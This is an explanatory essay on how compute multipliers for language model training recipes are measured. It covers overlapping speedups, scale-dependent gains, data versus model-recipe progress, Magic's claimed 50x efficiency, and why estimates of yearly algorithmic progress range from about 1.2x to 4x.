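When two changes remove the same inefficiency, multiplying their separate speedups overstates the combined speedup. In the NanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track, Hyperball made AdamW 1.15x as fast, and tuned Muon was 1.69x as fast as AdamW. The product is 1.95x, but Muon with Hyperball needed exactly as many steps as tuned Muon alone.

The measured gain also depends on whether researchers add a change to the old recipe or remove it from the new one. In an invented example, the old recipe needs 100 units of compute. Either of two changes alone cuts this to 60, and both together cut it to 50. The measured gain from one change is then 40 units if researchers add it to the old recipe, but 10 if they remove it from the new one.

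| Test | Gain from each change | Product | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one change to the old recipe | 1.67x | 2.8x | 2x |
| Remove one change from the new recipe | 1.2x | 1.44x | 2x |

When changes overlap, as here, measuring them by adding each one alone overstates the total, and measuring them by removing each one alone understates it. When changes work well only together, the errors are reversed. Adding them one after another and keeping each gives the right total (1.67 × 1.2 = 2), but attributes most of the gain to whichever change comes first.

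In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the removal test on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older equivalent, tried a few learning rates for each, and compared the FLOPs needed to reach a validation loss of 5.3 nats.

| Part replaced | Gain from the modern version |
|---|---|
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
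| Activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Placement of normalisation, before each layer instead of after | 1.87x |
| Type of normalisation | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x |
| Optimizer, AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x |

Gundlach and colleagues also built a transformer with older versions of everything in the table except the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should need 3.55x fewer FLOPs than this one, but the measured difference was 1.33x. Overlap between the improvements can't explain the shortfall, because when each gain is measured by removing one improvement, overlap would make the product lower than the measured difference. The improvements seem to depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the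 original car.

The discrepancy may be smaller than those two figures suggest. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training curves, which are probably closer to how the researchers measured the separate gains, give a joint gain of 2.7x. By that measure, the product is about 30% too high.

Gundlach and colleagues report a second comparison that starts from an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The product was 21.7x and the joint gain was 7.9x, but the product includes the same 3.55x, so the comparison mostly repeats the first discrepancy. A loss of 5.3 nats is also very high, equivalent to a typical probability of 0.5% for the correct token, and the parts may interact differently in useful models.

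### Gains that grow with scale

The size of a gain can depend on how much compute a run uses. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and subtracted an assumed irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. The remaining loss fell as the 0.093 power of compute for transformers but only as the 0.067 power for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal shows how the transformer's compute multiplier changes:

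$$\text{multiplier} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

C is the transformer's compute in FLOPs. Increasing C tenfold more than doubles the multiplier, even though neither recipe changes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many FLOPs as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4 nats.

By contrast, the combined multiplier for most of the smaller changes stays roughly constant, because the exponent for the older transformer was 0.089, almost the same as for the modern one. *Mixture of Experts* (2025) argues that even a constant multiplier is unusual, and that the gains from most changes to a model's design do not persist as the model grows.

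To estimate the total gain from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x |
| Kaplan's advice on model size to Hoffmann's | 3.7x |
| Other changes, including 2x for mixture-of-experts | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain could be as low as 20x. A claim that recipes became thousands of times more efficient is therefore incomplete without a compute budget. A university group training small models would have gained far less than a large company.

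The 3,360x figure is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the rule of 6, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485x, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be almost 36,000x. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

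### Better text and better model recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from training text with the gains from the rest of the recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipe and text with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, looking for the best model size each time. Since losses on different training text are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

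At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the 2025 text gave a compute multiplier of 12.0x over the 2019 text, and the 2025 model recipe gave 3.7x over the 2019 one. The product of the two is 44x. But when Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Their interval for the yearly rate gives 11x to 20x over the same six years.

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a sum of one effect for the text and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. This is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. Because the text has the larger effect, the sum could fit well even if a newer recipe adds little when the text is already good. Each combination also had only one run. Finally, effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply as savings in FLOPs, because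 scores do not rise at a steady rate with compute.

Scale may explain some of the shortfall. A model with both improvements reaches the 2019 score using less than 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the joint test measures the new recipe in a smaller run than the separate tests do. Any gain that grows with compute would be smaller in that run.

The 12.0x and 3.7x also depend on the choice of tests and settings. Models trained on the Pile, which includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test English prose. A coding benchmark might reverse the ranking. Every run used the same tokenizer, batch size and maximum text length, so the 3.7x excludes any gains from better tokenizers, larger batches or longer texts. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate and expect the true uncertainty to be larger than their error bars.

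It is unclear how the comparison would change in a large run. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so a much larger run would have to repeat it many times, which would favour the newer collections. But Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering because they have spare capacity. They also argue that many model improvements matter mainly because they make very large runs possible, which a compute multiplier at 10¹⁹ FLOPs can't measure.

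### Magic's claim of 50x

Magic, a company that develops coding models, claims a much larger multiplier for its own recipe. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports that the recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, the pre-trained version of DeepSeek's large model, with about 50x fewer FLOPs.

Magic measured perplexity, in bits per byte, on held-out text. It trained models at four budgets from roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOPs, fitted a curve to their losses, and used the curve to estimate the compute its recipe would need to match each rival. In the closest direct comparison, a Magic model trained with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOPs and V4 Pro, trained with 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the rule of 6, both scored 0.202 bits per byte on private code.

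| Held-out text | Against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48x | 31x | 47x |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45x | 41x | 35x |
| Computer science papers | 120x | 108x | 69x |
| Mathematics papers | 21x | 16x | 22x |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127x | 58x | 15x |

The multiplier ranges from 15x to 127x, depending on the test and the rival. Differences in training text could explain much of this variation. Magic wants a model for coding and AI research, and gives less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and notable people. If code makes up four times as large a share of one model's text as of another's, the first model trains on four times as much code for the same FLOPs, and its advantage on code comes partly at the expense of other subjects. Magic credits its gains to data curation as well as to the model's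 design, optimizer and training objective, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Kimi K3, another company's model, generated the maths solutions, so that test partly measures how well each model predicts Kimi's style.

Model size may account for another part of the 50x. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 675 for each parameter the model uses per token, which is far above the Chinchilla ratio. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would reach the same loss with about a third of the FLOPs, according to the refitted Chinchilla curve from earlier. That curve was fitted to much smaller dense models, so the factor of three is only a rough guide. Magic doesn't give its own parameter and token counts, so we can't tell how much of this saving is in its figure.

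Magic removed test passages that closely resembled its own training text. It couldn't do the same for the rivals' training text, but any overlap there would favour the rivals. Another company, Fireworks, checked the rivals' scores, but nobody outside Magic appears to have checked Magic's own. Magic had not released the model when it published its scores.

Models with matching perplexity may also perform differently once training is finished. The Magic model that matched V4 Pro's perplexity on code solved 31% of a set of competition maths problems after a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at problems. V4 Pro solved 65%, though it had presumably had far more reinforcement learning.

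Magic also reports that its latest recipe is 505x as efficient as its version from late 2024, in stages of 1.9x, 11x and 24x. Multiplying these figures is valid if they use the same target, because each compares a complete recipe with the one before. But the 2024 version was a weak starting point. V4 Pro's recipe is 5.6x as efficient as that version on the same chart, so the first 5.6x of Magic's gain only brought it level with V4 Pro.

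Magic tests changes on three models spanning a factor of 100 in compute and keeps only those that the trend suggests will help at full size. The company found that many ideas that speed up tiny models in the NanoGPT speedrun don't improve large ones.

### Why yearly rates disagree

Estimates of how fast recipes improve range from about 1.2x to 4x a year. The best-known one comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who analysed hundreds of published models. They added yearly growth to Hoffmann's formula:

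$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{b}}$$

Here t is the time in years, and g and h are the rates at which better recipes make parameters and tokens, respectively, more effective. If a newer model is better than its size and token count predict, the difference therefore counts as progress in recipes, whether it comes from a new design, cleaner text or better tuning.

| Source | What is compared | Gain per year |
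|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, model recipes | Small runs on the same text | 1.24x |
| Patel and Han, text | Small runs with the same recipe | 1.51x |
| Patel and Han, both | Small runs, everything updated | 1.57x |
| Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun | Small model of fixed size, same text and target loss | about 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Newer recipes against an LSTM, with compute rising each year | 2.1x |
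| Ho and colleagues | Published models of many sizes | 2.8x |

Part of the gap comes from the training text, which the speedrun holds fixed while published models use better text each year. Another part comes from scale, since compute for notable models has grown about 4.1x a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that growth alone would raise a transformer's multiplier over an LSTM by about 63% a year. If the same series of models is measured against an ordinary transformer instead, the yearly gain is zero, because a mixture-of-experts model has a constant multiplier of about 2x over that baseline in their analysis.

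Time is also hard to separate from scale in the published record, because newer models tend to be larger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this could cut the total gain since 2012 by a factor of ten.

An annual rate also depends on the dates used to calculate it. The speedrun's 1.6x a year spreads a gain of about 30x over the seven years since GPT-2, although contestants achieved it in under two. The 2.8x a year from Ho's group corresponds to a doubling every eight months, but their total of 22,000x works out at only 2.5x a year over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

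The scale effect is smaller when a company measures its own progress over a shorter period. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the new model, the gain is 3.3x. If the company instead trains the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, the gain is 2.5x. The first figure suits a company whose budget is growing, and the second measures the new recipe's gain at the old budget.

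Some estimates may count the same gain twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that progress was about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes gains also counted as hardware growth. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Calling that a 1.5x improvement in the recipe and multiplying it by the growth in the number of chips counts the same gain twice. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, lists utilisation figures of 30% to 55% for large training efforts from 2019 to 2025, so this source of gains has not kept compounding.

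Byrnes also suggests a breakdown of nanochat's roughly 600x reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2: 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from more efficient software and 8x from better text. These are guesses chosen to multiply to 600x, but they illustrate how little of a large fall in cost may come from the learning method. A 5x gain over seven years is about 1.26x a year, close to the 1.24x that Patel and Han measured for model recipes.

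Figures from different stages of training can also get mixed up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOPs. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also publishes the company's pre-training loss over time, which isn't affected by reinforcement learning because that comes later. Combining this loss with the total FLOPs would therefore make pre-training look less efficient than it was.
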